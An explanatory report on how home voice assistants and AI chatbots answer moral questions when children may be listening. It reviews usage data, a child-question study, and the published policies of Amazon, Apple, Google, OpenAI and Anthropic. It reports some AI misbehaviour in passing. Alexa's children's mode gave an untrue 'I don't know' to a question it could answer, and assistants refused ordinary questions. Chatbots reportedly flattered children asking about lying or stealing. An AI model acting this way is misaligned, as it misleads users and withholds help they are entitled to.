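# How voice assistants should answer moral questions in shared homes

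## Moral questions asked aloud at home

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistants are the best known. At home they mostly run on smart speakers or smart displays, which are speakers with screens. People mainly use them to play music, look things up and control other devices, according to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023). But anyone in the room can also ask whether something is right or wrong, and the assistant has to reply aloud in front of whoever is there.

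People defend four kinds of reply to moral questions. A deferral sends the asker to a parent or another trusted person. A balanced answer gives the main positions and endorses none. A directive answer states what is right or wrong and why. The fourth kind is adapted to the listener, and is often a filtered response, which the maker restricts because the listener is, or may be, a child. The choice among them depends partly on ethics and partly on practical matters, such as what information the device can get about the people around it.

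About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. Radio Ink's *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* gives the exact share as 35%, with ownership at 41% among people aged 30 to 49 and 24% among those 65 and over. Parks Associates' *New data highlights key metrics informing leading consumer electronics companies and platforms* gives a higher figure, 51% of households, probably in part because the market research firm counts only homes with internet access and includes smart displays. In Britain, about 49% of adults say they own a voice-activated speaker, up from 38% four years earlier, though growth has stalled, according to Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026* (2026).

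In May 2025, 37% of American parents with a child aged 12 or under reported that the child used a voice assistant. The share rises with age in Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, from 27% at ages two to four to 36% at five to seven and 53% at 11 and 12. Only 3% of parents of five-to-seven-year-olds reported that the child used an AI chatbot. This comparison slightly overstates the role of voice assistants, because under the wording in Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025), parents could count a child who only listened to music or who used Siri on a parent's phone. Even so, for a child who cannot yet read, a voice assistant is probably the first machine that answers questions.

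### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose someone at a kitchen table asks, "Alexa, is it wrong to eat animals?" Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes how the system handles a spoken request. The device sends no audio anywhere until it detects a sound pattern that matches the wake word, here "Alexa". It then streams a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud, where more powerful software checks the wake word again, because the name "Alex" or a voice on television can activate a speaker by mistake. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, which the system uses to work out what the person wants.

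A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then writes the reply. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, an Amazon executive said that for Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, Amazon starts with its own Nova models and treats the AI company Anthropic as an important partner. Finally, a synthetic voice, which Amazon now also generates with a large model, reads the reply aloud.

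Engineers call this series of speech recognition, text model and speech synthesis a "cascade", as does *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). Only text passes between the parts, which is a weakness here. As *TASTE2* (2026) points out, emotion, intonation and speaking rate therefore cannot influence the language model. If a six-year-old and the child's grandmother each ask "Is abortion wrong?", the model receives the same three words.

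Another component has to distinguish between speakers. This is usually a voice profile, a stored voice sample that lets a device recognise a household member. Profiles are optional, and a visitor will normally not have one. Amazon deletes its version, called voice ID, if the account holder chooses not to save voice recordings. Software can also estimate a speaker's age from their voice, but it makes errors.

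A speech language model takes in audio directly, so in principle it could use the sound of a voice as well as the words, but it is doubtful how much current models do this. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three openly available speech models with matching cascades, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to the same text model that sits inside the speech model. Each pair differed only in whether the text model received a transcript or audio. When one of the speech models, Ultravox, and its matching cascade both put a news story in the wrong category, they picked the same wrong category 96% of the time, as one would expect where the words are enough. The voice ought to help in recognising emotion in clips from the television series *Friends*, but the strongest cascade got 52% right, the three open speech models between 30% and 44%, and Google's Gemini 2.0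 Flash 52%. Gemini was better than the cascade at spotting sarcasm, 68% to 60%.

Billa also added background babble as loud as the speaker. Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative then fell by about 10 percentage points, while the cascade's fell by less than 3. A kitchen at dinnertime is closer to that condition than to a quiet laboratory. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several releases old, and none of Billa's tasks tested whether a model could tell who was speaking or how old they were, so the experiment doesn't show what a newer model could learn about a speaker. It does suggest that a model given raw audio may not use it.

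### What a typed chat has that a kitchen lacks

Someone who types a moral question into a chatbot on a phone usually has their own account, reads the answer alone and can scroll back to anything they missed. A smart speaker is a shared device, meaning that several people in a household use and overhear it, whoever owns the account. The assistant does not know who is asking or who else can hear, a condition this report calls audience uncertainty. An overhearer is someone who hears the answer but did not ask the question.

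Newer features add to the uncertainty. Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo speakers, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. This means a child can finish an exchange that a parent started.

Without a screen, a voice assistant cannot show a link, a list of positions or a qualification for the user to reread. Seymour and colleagues observe that it is hard to convey briefly in speech where information comes from and how accurate it is. A smart display helps with this, but other people in the room can still hear the reply. Amazon also keeps recordings, transcripts and Alexa's responses in a history that the account holder can review unless they have deleted it. A fifteen-year-old who asks the kitchen speaker a moral question may have no text to reread, while a parent who holds the account can read the exchange the next morning.

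### Contested, settled and merely sensitive

A contested moral question is one on which informed, reasonable people disagree, such as whether eating animals is wrong. A settled moral question is one on which people of nearly all moral outlooks agree, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong. These definitions describe how much people agree, so a contested question may still have a correct answer, and someone may even have found it.

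"Where do babies come from?" is a sensitive factual question rather than a moral one. Nobody disputes the facts, but parents care about whether their child should hear them now, in how much detail, and from whom. Either kind of question may make a parent uncomfortable, so the two are easy to confuse, but a filter built for one will miss the other. The moral question "Is it wrong to eat animals?" contains no word that an adult would hide from a five-year-old, and an assistant could answer it in language suited to that age and still contradict what the child's parents believe.

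Many real questions are of more than one kind. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question that bears on the moral question of whether catching them is wrong. "Is abortion wrong?" is contested, and it is also sensitive when a young child is nearby.

### What children ask a speaker

The most detailed count is now dated. *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* (Lovato, Piper and Wartella, 2019) covers 18 families, each with a child of five or six, who kept a Google Home Mini for about two weeks. None had owned a smart speaker before. The researchers downloaded the logs and picked out the questions. They had trained the device to recognize each child's voice, but the speaker labels in the logs were often wrong or missing, so they worked out who had asked each question by listening.

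The 18 children asked 924 questions, 77% of them in the first week. Each child asked between 8 and 146.

| Subject | Share of the children's questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 24% | "How are pillows made?" |
| Culture | 21% | "Do unicorns exist?" |
| Practical matters | 18% | "Where's the closest park?" |
| The assistant itself | 15% | "How old are you?" |
| The child and family | 9% | "What's my name?" |
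| Language | 5% | "What does sassy mean?" |
| Mathematics | 3% | "What is 8 divided by 2?" |
| Jokes | 2% | "Why did the chicken cross the road?" |

None of the eight subjects in the table covers right and wrong. This is only weak evidence that the children never asked moral questions, because the researchers were sorting fact-finding questions and may have put a moral one under another heading. About 20 questions fit none of the eight subjects, some because they used made-up words. The families also knew that researchers would read the logs. Lovato and colleagues suspect that this made the adults ask less freely, and people might be especially reluctant to ask about a family quarrel when their questions are being logged.

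The device transcribed 89% of the questions correctly but fully answered only 50%. It partly answered another 8%, missed the point of 14% and refused 22%, mostly with variations on "I don't know how to help with that". The refusals included "Where do people come from?", which the child may have meant as a sensitive factual question, and requests for advice such as "What should we bring to the beach today?" The beach question is about as close as the published examples come to a moral question, because it asks what someone should do. The device also handled "why" questions badly. When one girl learned from it that squirrels do not particularly like pumpkins, she asked why they eat them, and the device replied with an apology. Since children usually want a reason after hearing that something is wrong, a moral conversation with this device would probably have ended after one turn.

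The unicorn question in the study's title shows a different failure, a harmless case of audience uncertainty. A five-year-old asked whether unicorns exist, and the smart speaker replied with a joke that they are everywhere, "even in the tech industry". Her mother complained that an answer written to amuse adults had misled a child who was asking seriously.

Since then the refusals have become less of a safeguard, if they ever were one. Amazon now tells customers that they can ask Alexa+ "almost any question". An assistant built on a language model can discuss the ethics of eating meat at length, so its maker has to decide how it should answer questions that the older device would often have refused.

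There is little newer evidence on what families ask. When Amazon launched a children's feature in 2023, it said children asked Alexa more than 25 million questions a month and named animals and nature as favourite topics. 10News listed popular questions from users of all ages in 2025, including some about celebrities and "What does AI stand for?" *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) summarises research in which children used assistants for information and entertainment, often politely, and sometimes described them as part of the family. Seymour and colleagues sorted 117 ethics papers into nine areas of concern, including privacy, accessibility and misinformation. How assistants answer moral questions was not one of the nine, although their search stopped in 2021.

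Nobody appears to have published a count of the moral questions people ask home speakers. They may well be rare, but the total could still be large. If one in a thousand of those 25 million monthly questions were moral (a rate invented here to illustrate scale), children alone would be asking Alexa 25,000 moral questions a month.

### Three test questions

Abstract proposals about what an assistant should say are easier to judge against particular cases, and three will do most of the work.

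At dinner, a voice that matches no profile asks the assistant, "Is it wrong to eat animals?" The person asking could be a seven-year-old looking at a sausage, a teenager who gave up meat last week, or a guest teasing the host. The question is contested, and some of the people at the table are probably eating meat. A plain yes or no puts the assistant on one side of whatever argument is going on. "Ask your parents" is a reasonable reply to the seven-year-old but would sound ridiculous to the guest.

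The wording of *"Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?"* suggests that a child is asking, even without voice recognition. The question is close to settled, since few moral outlooks approve of small children hitting each other out of revenge, but families differ about self-defence, and some parents do tell a child to hit back. It is also urgent, because the brother may be standing there, a parent may be upstairs, and a furious six-year-old could take a survey of views on retaliation as permission.

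When an adult asks "Is abortion wrong?" with a child in earshot, a voice profile can correctly identify the adult but cannot detect the child, who has not spoken. The adult has a fair claim to a serious answer on a contested question, and the child may then ask a sensitive factual question about what an abortion is. An assistant that always allowed for a silent child would have to treat every adult in a family home as though a child were listening.

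## What the makers have their assistants say

None of the large makers appears to have published what its home assistant should say to any of those three questions. Outsiders have to infer the makers' choices from public policies, one leaked set of guidelines and answers given to journalists. But a language model may not follow its maker's policy, and an answer that a reporter heard once may have changed a week later. Most of the answers on record concern sensitive facts, so they are better evidence about children's questions on sex and death than about questions of right and wrong.

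### Amazon's written answers for children

In 2018 Amazon offered FreeTime, a forerunner of today's Amazon Kids, to American parents. It let them set time limits and block explicit songs, and it also changed what Alexa said. The Associated Press asked Alexa the same questions with FreeTime off and on, and GeekWire (2018) published the results.

| Question | Regular Alexa | Alexa with FreeTime on |
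|---|---|---|
| Where do babies come from? | "Babies are made through the process of reproduction." | "how they're made would be a better question for a grown-up" |
| What happens when you die? | "Sorry, I'm not sure." | A hard question; ask a family member, a teacher or a friend you trust |
| Is Santa Claus real? | A pun about Santa making people "ho-ho-hopeful" | Check whether the cookies are gone on Christmas morning |
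| What is marijuana? | A dictionary definition, including its use for pleasure and pain relief | "I am not able to answer that." |
| Who is Stormy Daniels? | An adult film actress from Baton Rouge | "Sorry, I don't know that." |

Only the children's answers about babies and death are deferrals. Alexa refused to answer about marijuana and Stormy Daniels, who was then in the news. Its refusal about Daniels was also untrue, since the same service could answer when the children's setting was off.

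In the Santa answer, Amazon had Alexa offer evidence for a story that parents tell but do not believe, when it could have just kept quiet. So the company was willing to back up what a family tells its children, at least when a great many American families tell the same story. Families have no such shared story about eating animals.

The question about death is the closest of the five to a moral one, because parents' answers often depend on their religion. Regular Alexa had no answer. The children's version said the question was hard and suggested people to ask, including teachers and friends, so Amazon was not reserving the subject for parents.

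Amazon told the Associated Press that it had worked with child psychologists on some of the answers, and that Alexa "isn't intended to be a replacement parent or caregiver". The company wanted to "point the child to a trusted adult when applicable". In another statement from the time, quoted by Bailiwick Express, Amazon said Alexa's "core personality and intelligence" stayed the same with children while some answers changed. In an undated guide for parents on its website, Amazon repeats that Alexa is not designed to replace parents, and asks them to be around to answer questions. Amazon doesn't specify in any of these statements which topics count as sensitive, or whether questions about right and wrong do.

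### Alexa+ and the Kids switch

With Alexa+, a short list of prepared answers no longer covers what a child might hear. In November 2025 the technology columnist Larry Magid compared an Echo Dot Kids, Amazon's speaker for children, with a regular Echo. Amazon supplied the children's speaker for review, and Magid's organisation, ConnectSafely, receives money from Amazon Kids and other technology companies. The quotations are probably accurate despite these ties, but Magid reported only a couple of comparisons.

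In *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, Magid (2025) describes asking the children's Echo and the regular Echo who Adolf Hitler was. The children's version described a person who "lived a long time ago in Germany" and led the country "at a very difficult time when many people were hurt" in a big war. The regular Echo gave a longer, more explicit answer, which Magid thought would disturb young children.

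Few moral questions are as settled as whether Hitler did wrong. Yet nothing in the reply for children, as Magid quotes it, connects Hitler with the people who were hurt. A child could conclude that he just happened to be in charge during a bad time. The filtered response left out the moral judgment along with the upsetting detail, though an adult can tell a six-year-old that a leader did terrible things without describing them. Magid did not ask whether Hitler was bad, and Alexa might have answered that question well.

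When asked about birth control, the children's version called it a topic "best discussed with a trusted grown-up like a parent or doctor". It said such a person could explain it in a way that was right for the child, and offered to talk about another part of growing up. The regular Echo gave a detailed and medically accurate explanation. The deferral is kinder than the one from 2018, but Amazon's position on sex had hardly changed in seven years, even though the underlying technology had. It is not public whether people at Amazon still write some of these replies or the model produces them under instructions.

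Magid is an adult but got the children's answers because Kids mode applies to the whole device. A parent has to log in to an Amazon account to turn it off, and Alexa then treats the user as an adult. An Echo can therefore be fail-safe, treating an unidentified speaker as a child, or fail-open, treating one as an adult, depending on a setting somebody chose at setup. In Kids mode, it may refer a grandmother who asks about abortion to a trusted grown-up, while outside that mode a six-year-old it does not recognise gets the same answers as an adult.

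The parents' guide describes a remedy that Amazon was still planning at the time, a child's voice profile that would make any Echo in the house change its settings when it hears that child. The guide also mentions an age filter, which affects only the Amazon Kids+ subscription library and web browsing. If that is still the case, a three-year-old and a twelve-year-old would presumably hear the same spoken answer about death, which is hard to defend because a twelve-year-old may have been to a funeral.

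In 2026 Amazon also added an adults-only "Sassy" style to Alexa+, which already had Brief, Chill and Sweet styles. The new style is sarcastic and may swear. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode* reports that the ordinary limits still apply, including those on hate speech, explicit sexual content and personal attacks. Amazon warns of "mature subject matter", disables the style when Amazon Kids is on, and may require an identity check such as Face ID on iPhones.

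That check establishes who turned the style on but not who is listening when the assistant answers, and ConsumerAffairs sensibly advises parents to look at the settings of shared devices. A style is supposed to change only the tone, but tone is part of the answer to a moral question. A sarcastic reply to "Is it wrong to eat animals?" makes fun of someone in the room, even if its content is balanced.

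### Apple's leaked rules for Siri

Apple did not publish its rules for Siri. A contractor who had helped check Siri's responses leaked internal documents dated June 2018 to The Guardian, which reported on them in 2019. One guideline read, "In nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view," according to Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo*. Apple also described Siri in the documents as non-human, placeless and genderless.

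Apple's documents on Siri covered "sensitive topics" such as feminism and the MeToo movement against sexual harassment. Developers could choose "don't engage", "deflect" or "inform", which meant giving facts from an outside source. City AM's *Apple rewrote Siri to ‘deflect’ feminism and #MeToo questions* quotes the instructions that Siri should be "guarded" with potentially controversial content and that developers should take care to be neutral when deflecting a direct question.

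For The Next Web's *Apple wants Siri to stay neutral on feminism* (2019), the writer asked Siri what it thought about feminism, and it replied, "It seems to me that all humans should be treated equally." It gave almost the same reply to a question about women's rights. Asked about men's rights or MeToo, Siri said, "It's your opinion that counts." It also declined to choose between Republicans and Democrats, joking that it could not weigh in on an "Earth-based political system".

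The first of those replies is less neutral than Apple seems to have intended. Siri made a moral claim, that all humans should be treated equally, without listing any opposing view. Apple avoided the word "feminist", which many people who accept the claim would not use of themselves. So the practice was closer to giving a directive answer on the settled part of the question and staying silent on the contested part. "It's your opinion that counts" instead leaves the question to the asker, which is harmless enough for an adult but would be a strange answer to give a child who wants to know whether hitting is allowed.

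Unlike Apple's Siri, a Google Home answered directly when asked whether it was a feminist. It said it was "a strong believer in equality" and "definitely" considered itself one, according to We Hunted the Mammoth's *Apple’s Siri programmed to deflect questions about feminism with carefully evasive answers* (2019), a post on a personal blog. Both companies were writing lines for a character, and the question was about that character, so the contrast is good evidence of how each wanted its product to come across. It is weaker evidence of how either would have handled "Is abortion wrong?"

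Apple did have Siri respond firmly to abuse. Siri used to answer a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could", but Apple's rewrite changed the reply to "I'm not going to respond to that", which Alexa already said in response to sexual comments. The Next Web reports that users had petitioned both Apple and Amazon for tougher replies. Public pressure could therefore lead a company to have its assistant take a stand, at least where few customers would openly oppose it.

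In 2019, when Siri mostly chose among prepared lines, Apple told the press that its approach was "to be factual with inclusive responses rather than offer opinions". Apple released a rebuilt Siri with its iPhone software in September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). The company has apparently published no document on how the new version should treat contested questions, so the 2019 statement remains the nearest thing to a public policy.

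Google's rules probably do not fill the gap. Apple worked with Google on the new Siri (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*), but the assistant runs on what Apple calls Apple Foundation Models, partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Federighi, the Apple executive in charge of Siri, said Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys (MacDailyNews, 2026, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*).

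*Siri AI is coming to newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) listed the compatible hardware in June as iPhones, iPads, Macs, the Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset, but not the HomePod, Apple's home speaker. Unless Apple has since extended the new version to the HomePod, a family with one in the kitchen may get one kind of answer from the speaker and another from a phone.

### Google's range of views

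Of the three assistant makers, only Google has a clear public policy on moral disagreement. *Our approach to the Gemini app* lists moral beliefs, politics and religion as potentially divisive topics. On these topics, Google assumes the user wants "a balanced presentation of multiple points of view" unless they have asked for a particular perspective. Someone who asks for Gemini's opinion without giving their own should hear a range of views. Gemini should also not judge the user's views.

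Under this policy, the assistant gives a balanced answer to "Is it wrong to eat animals?" The feminist answers Google Home gave in 2019 would break the policy, because an assistant asked for its own opinion is now supposed to give other people's views. Google does not explain what changes when the user shares a view first. That could matter a good deal at a dinner table. If someone says "I think meat is fine, don't you?" and the assistant passes no judgment, it may sound to everyone else as though it agrees.

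The examples show that Google does not want balance everywhere. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that the claim is false before mentioning the popular arguments for it. None of the examples has a user asking about a moral view that nearly everyone rejects. The closest is "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?", which Google lists among the questions that models handle badly. Google says that the answer to such a question may be common sense, and that models have trouble with it because so few people have written a serious answer.

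Google accepts that some moral questions have obvious answers but gives no method for identifying them. "Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?" might or might not count as one. A model that had learned to give a range of views whenever a question sounded moral would do so here, even if the child asking was about to hit back.

Google's separate list of forbidden outputs, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, does not help. It prohibits such things as instructions for self-harm, gratuitous violence and statements that dehumanise people. A calm argument for or against eating meat breaks none of these rules, whoever is listening. The guidelines do say that context matters, but they mention only educational, documentary, artistic or scientific contexts.

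Practice has not always matched the policy. An undated article in Android Authority complained that Gemini was too restrictive and refused basic political questions. Google says it aims for Gemini to refuse less often over time. The policy page seems to be old, as it still says that Gems, customised versions of Gemini, are coming "soon".

A parent has to switch Gemini on for children under 13. Google also adds filters for minors signed in to their own accounts, partly to stop Gemini from claiming human emotions or playing a harmful character. On its help page, Google asks parents to teach children that Gemini is not a friend and not for "personal problems or secrets". That advice covers a quarrel with a brother, but a child who has just been hit will probably not remember it.

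All of this applies to Gemini on phones and the web. For Gemini for Home, the version for smart home devices, Google gives parents separate guidance and filters that a household can set. A child usually isn't signed in on a kitchen speaker, so filters tied to a child's account don't apply there.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The companies that make language models have written much more about moral questions than the companies that make speakers. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, records that the February 2025 version told models to "assume an objective point of view" and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In its announcement of that version, OpenAI asked for thoughtful engagement with politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda.

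OpenAI placed the rule about objectivity at what it calls the user level, which means that a user can override it. That is a private choice on a phone, but in a shared home, a teenager who tells the assistant to argue like a committed vegan changes the answer for everyone listening.

In one worked example from the version that OpenAI (2025) published that October, a user asks for ideas for taunting a boy at school for being gay. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to mock anyone's identity and offers to think of jokes that put nobody down. It acts on a moral judgment without stating it. For a user drawn to an extremist group, OpenAI explicitly asked for a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner". This approach works when the user wants help with something, but a child who asks whether hitting back is allowed wants the judgment itself, and changing the subject would not answer the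 question.

OpenAI also did not insist on two sides every time. When a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is harmful, the assistant in the approved reply writes it and cites the major medical bodies. A refusal counts as a violation.

In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a political candidate. The approved reply offers general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but declines to tailor political persuasion to him. OpenAI also banned messages crafted to manipulate the political views of a particular group, such as a letter aimed at young Black men in support of abortion bans. An assistant that chose its moral arguments according to what it knew about each family member would come close to what this rule prohibits, though the rule was plainly not meant to cover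 simplifying an explanation of abortion for a nine-year-old.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, then published a restructured version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups its guidance under five values. Models should do what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Supporting agency would tend to mean helping people think a moral question through. Care might cover someone who overhears the answer, although this is an inference and OpenAI may have had other people in mind.

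Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the restructured Spec with the old one and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide. He quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so do little to show a model what to do in difficult cases. This limits their use as a guide to answering a contested question at dinner. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully live up to the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

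OpenAI is more specific about young users. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT should put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to turn to trusted people offline, and neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults. The list of subjects that call for extra care includes self-harm, sexual role-play, drugs and keeping secrets about unsafe behaviour, but not moral disagreement. When OpenAI cannot confidently predict a user's age, it gives them the under-18 experience and lets adults prove their age, whereas an ordinary Echo defaults to the less protective setting.

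However, the prediction is about the account holder, and a kitchen speaker's account belongs to a parent, who is an adult.

The style section of the February 2025 Spec covered voice conversation, according to OpenAI. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed style guidance. That may have included the advice on speech.

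### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz observes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI works with principles and rules of action. The two companies still give their assistants similar guidance on contested questions. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. Claude should therefore, by default, give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It may politely decline to share its view if someone asks for it directly.

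Anthropic's constitution is more precise than Google's policy about where this reticence stops. The reticence is meant mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like it. This is close to the distinction between contested and settled questions, but Anthropic's example of a clear case, the shape of the earth, is a factual question rather than a moral one.

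Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but expects that Claude will sometimes meet children through other companies' products. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should adjust its answers when there are signs it is talking to a minor, but should not guess at age from inconclusive evidence. In a kitchen transcript, the test question "Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?" sounds like a child's, so Claude should answer it as one. The test question "Is it wrong to eat animals?" could come from anyone, so a seven-year-old who asked it would probably get an answer meant for an adult. The constitution has no separate rules for answers read aloud.

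It is unclear how much of this applies in the home. Alexa+ uses both Nova and Anthropic models, and a customer can't tell which one wrote a particular reply. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but even when Amazon uses one of those, it can add its own instructions and restrict what the model will discuss. The birth control answer on the Echo Dot Kids looks like the result of such a restriction, whichever model wrote it. Amazon does not seem to have published anything comparable on how Nova should handle a moral dispute.

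OpenAI's document applies even less directly to home assistants. Neither Amazon, in its account of Alexa+, nor Apple, in its account of the new Siri, describes it as governing the assistant. It matters here mostly because it indicates what a careful company thinks a good answer looks like, and because a family can put a phone on the table and talk to ChatGPT.

### The listener no rule mentions

These policies are all written for one user at a time. Amazon gives children's answers according to the device's mode. Google applies extra filters only when a minor has signed in, OpenAI estimates the account holder's age, and Anthropic has Claude look for signs that the person it is talking to is young. No maker appears to have published a rule for answering moral questions in front of a mixed audience.

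A parent might ask "Is abortion wrong?" while a child is colouring at the same table. On a regular Echo, Alexa will respond as if to an adult. The published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all point towards a balanced answer, and a fair account of the main positions has to explain what an abortion is, or at least assume that the listener knows. None of the companies tells its model whether to leave that out, soften it, or first ask who else is in the room. If the parent turns on Kids mode beforehand, the child hears nothing unsuitable, but the parent will probably not get an answer.

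## The case for sending the question back to the family

Companies have a commercial reason to like deferral, since an assistant that never answers a moral question is unlikely to offend a customer. There is also a serious moral argument for it, which is that teaching a child right and wrong is the parents' job. Parents have information about the child that the assistant lacks, such as whether the family dog died last week or which brother started the last five fights. They will also be there when the child has another question. The company has only sold the family a device. It has never met the child and won't have to deal with the effects of an answer, such as cooking for a six-year-old who has stopped eating meat.

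### Where parents get their authority

In *Family Values*, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that children need close relationships with adults who have authority over them. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), which defends the book, they ask when "because I am your parent" is a good answer to a child who asks what gives someone the right to decide. They think it is, but only within narrow limits. A parent is a fiduciary, someone who holds power on another person's behalf and must use it for that person's benefit. Parents therefore have only the rights that a loving and authoritative relationship requires.

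In *Family Values Reconsidered*, Brighouse and Swift (2017) argue that parents have a duty to bring up children who treat others justly, whatever else the parents believe, and a limited right to pass on their own values. Parents have this right because they can hardly be close to a child while hiding everything they care about. A religious parent, for example, may take a child to church to share something that matters to the parent. Brighouse and Swift are less sure whether the parent may also set out to make the child a believer, and they admit that their earlier book was unclear about this. The right ends where using it would stop the child from growing up able to examine and reject those values.

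A company has no family relationship with the child, so it cannot claim a parent's authority. Brighouse and Swift list whether a child eats meat, along with schooling and religious services, among the big decisions that parents usually make. A seven-year-old who asks the speaker "Is it wrong to eat animals?" is asking about one of those decisions. But Brighouse and Swift add that parents could have much less say over such matters without damaging family relationships.

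An assistant's lack of authority over a child does not mean it should keep quiet. Picture-book writers have no such authority either, and nobody objects when their books teach that stealing is wrong. On Brighouse and Swift's account, parents may keep other adults away from a child only where the contact would harm the child by disrupting the family relationship. The argument from standing is therefore strongest where a company's answer could turn a child against the way the household lives, as with eating meat. It is much weaker on cruelty, because parents have a duty to teach that cruelty is wrong anyway. *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values* (Robinson, 2017) supports parents' control more strongly, and readers who agree with it will want assistants to defer to parents on more questions.

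Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises both claims. Governments must respect the child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They must also respect the right and duty of parents to guide the child in using that freedom, in a manner "consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". So the freedom belongs to the child, and parents should guide less as the child matures. The convention binds governments, not companies such as Amazon, and the United States has never ratified it. Still, its principle supports deferring to parents far more for a six-year-old than for a fifteen-year-old.

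Some families have a further reason to distrust the company, because its assistant may favour one side without anyone intending it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies by a group of universities, which found that AI models systematically sideline religious perspectives. The models also steered people who asked about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. A devout family could reasonably doubt that such a model would answer their child's moral questions neutrally.

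Parents in Saudi Arabia have described this worry. For *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed 13 parents, 10 teachers and 8 young people. Parents said their children had asked chatbots whether it was fine to lie to parents or steal money, whether they could delay prayers, and whether their mother deserved respect. They said the chatbot mostly replied agreeably. This is second-hand evidence from a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but it is rare evidence that children ask an AI moral questions.

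One of the Saudi parents let the children search Google about religion but not ask ChatGPT. A search returns a confusing pile of links, so the children come to an adult to sort it out. Google didn't design its search page to send questions back to parents, but it had that effect in this home. A chatbot gives one fluent answer, which leaves the child no reason to come to an adult.

### What parents say they want

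*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence on what parents want. The researchers had a small OpenAI model invent exchanges between children and a chatbot, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 66. Four parents rated these, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that worried some of the four more than others. They then interviewed 24 other American parents, each with a child aged 6 to 18. Each parent looked at as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes, so about 15 parents judged a typical exchange.

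The invented children asked, among other things, how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught and how to get perfect scores in class. One told the chatbot, "I love you." When an exchange worried parents, they explained why and described how they would change the reply. The researchers sorted the changes into five kinds.

| What parents wanted the chatbot to do | Parents, out of 24 | Example |
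|---|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding | 19 | Explain that a locked door is locked for a reason |
| Find out what the child means, and respond to feelings | 17 | Ask a perfectionist what they are struggling with |
| Defer to human support | 16 | Suggest talking to a parent or guardian |
| Refuse, or cut part of the reply | 14 | Write no story about hurting someone |
| Match the child's age | 9 | Find an easier word than "asphyxiation" |

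Of the 16 parents who wanted the chatbot to defer to someone else, 10 wanted it to point to a parent or the family, and 7 mentioned other support, such as helplines. They wanted it to defer most for violence, self-harm and intense emotions. Parents also wanted replies to fit their family's values, but this was a general aim rather than one of the five kinds of change.

Two-thirds of these parents wanted deferral at least once, but the counts do not show that parents want it for moral questions. The parents read typed exchanges, presented as still images made to look like ChatGPT, and none posed a contested moral question. The nearest were a child who wanted to lie about their age online and another who wanted a "really mean roast" for someone at school, and both are close to settled. One parent wanted the chatbot to refuse the roast and say that it is not good to be mean to your friends,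 which is a directive answer. But a parent who is happy for a machine to explain why cruelty is wrong may feel quite differently when it explains why it is wrong to eat what the family is having for dinner.

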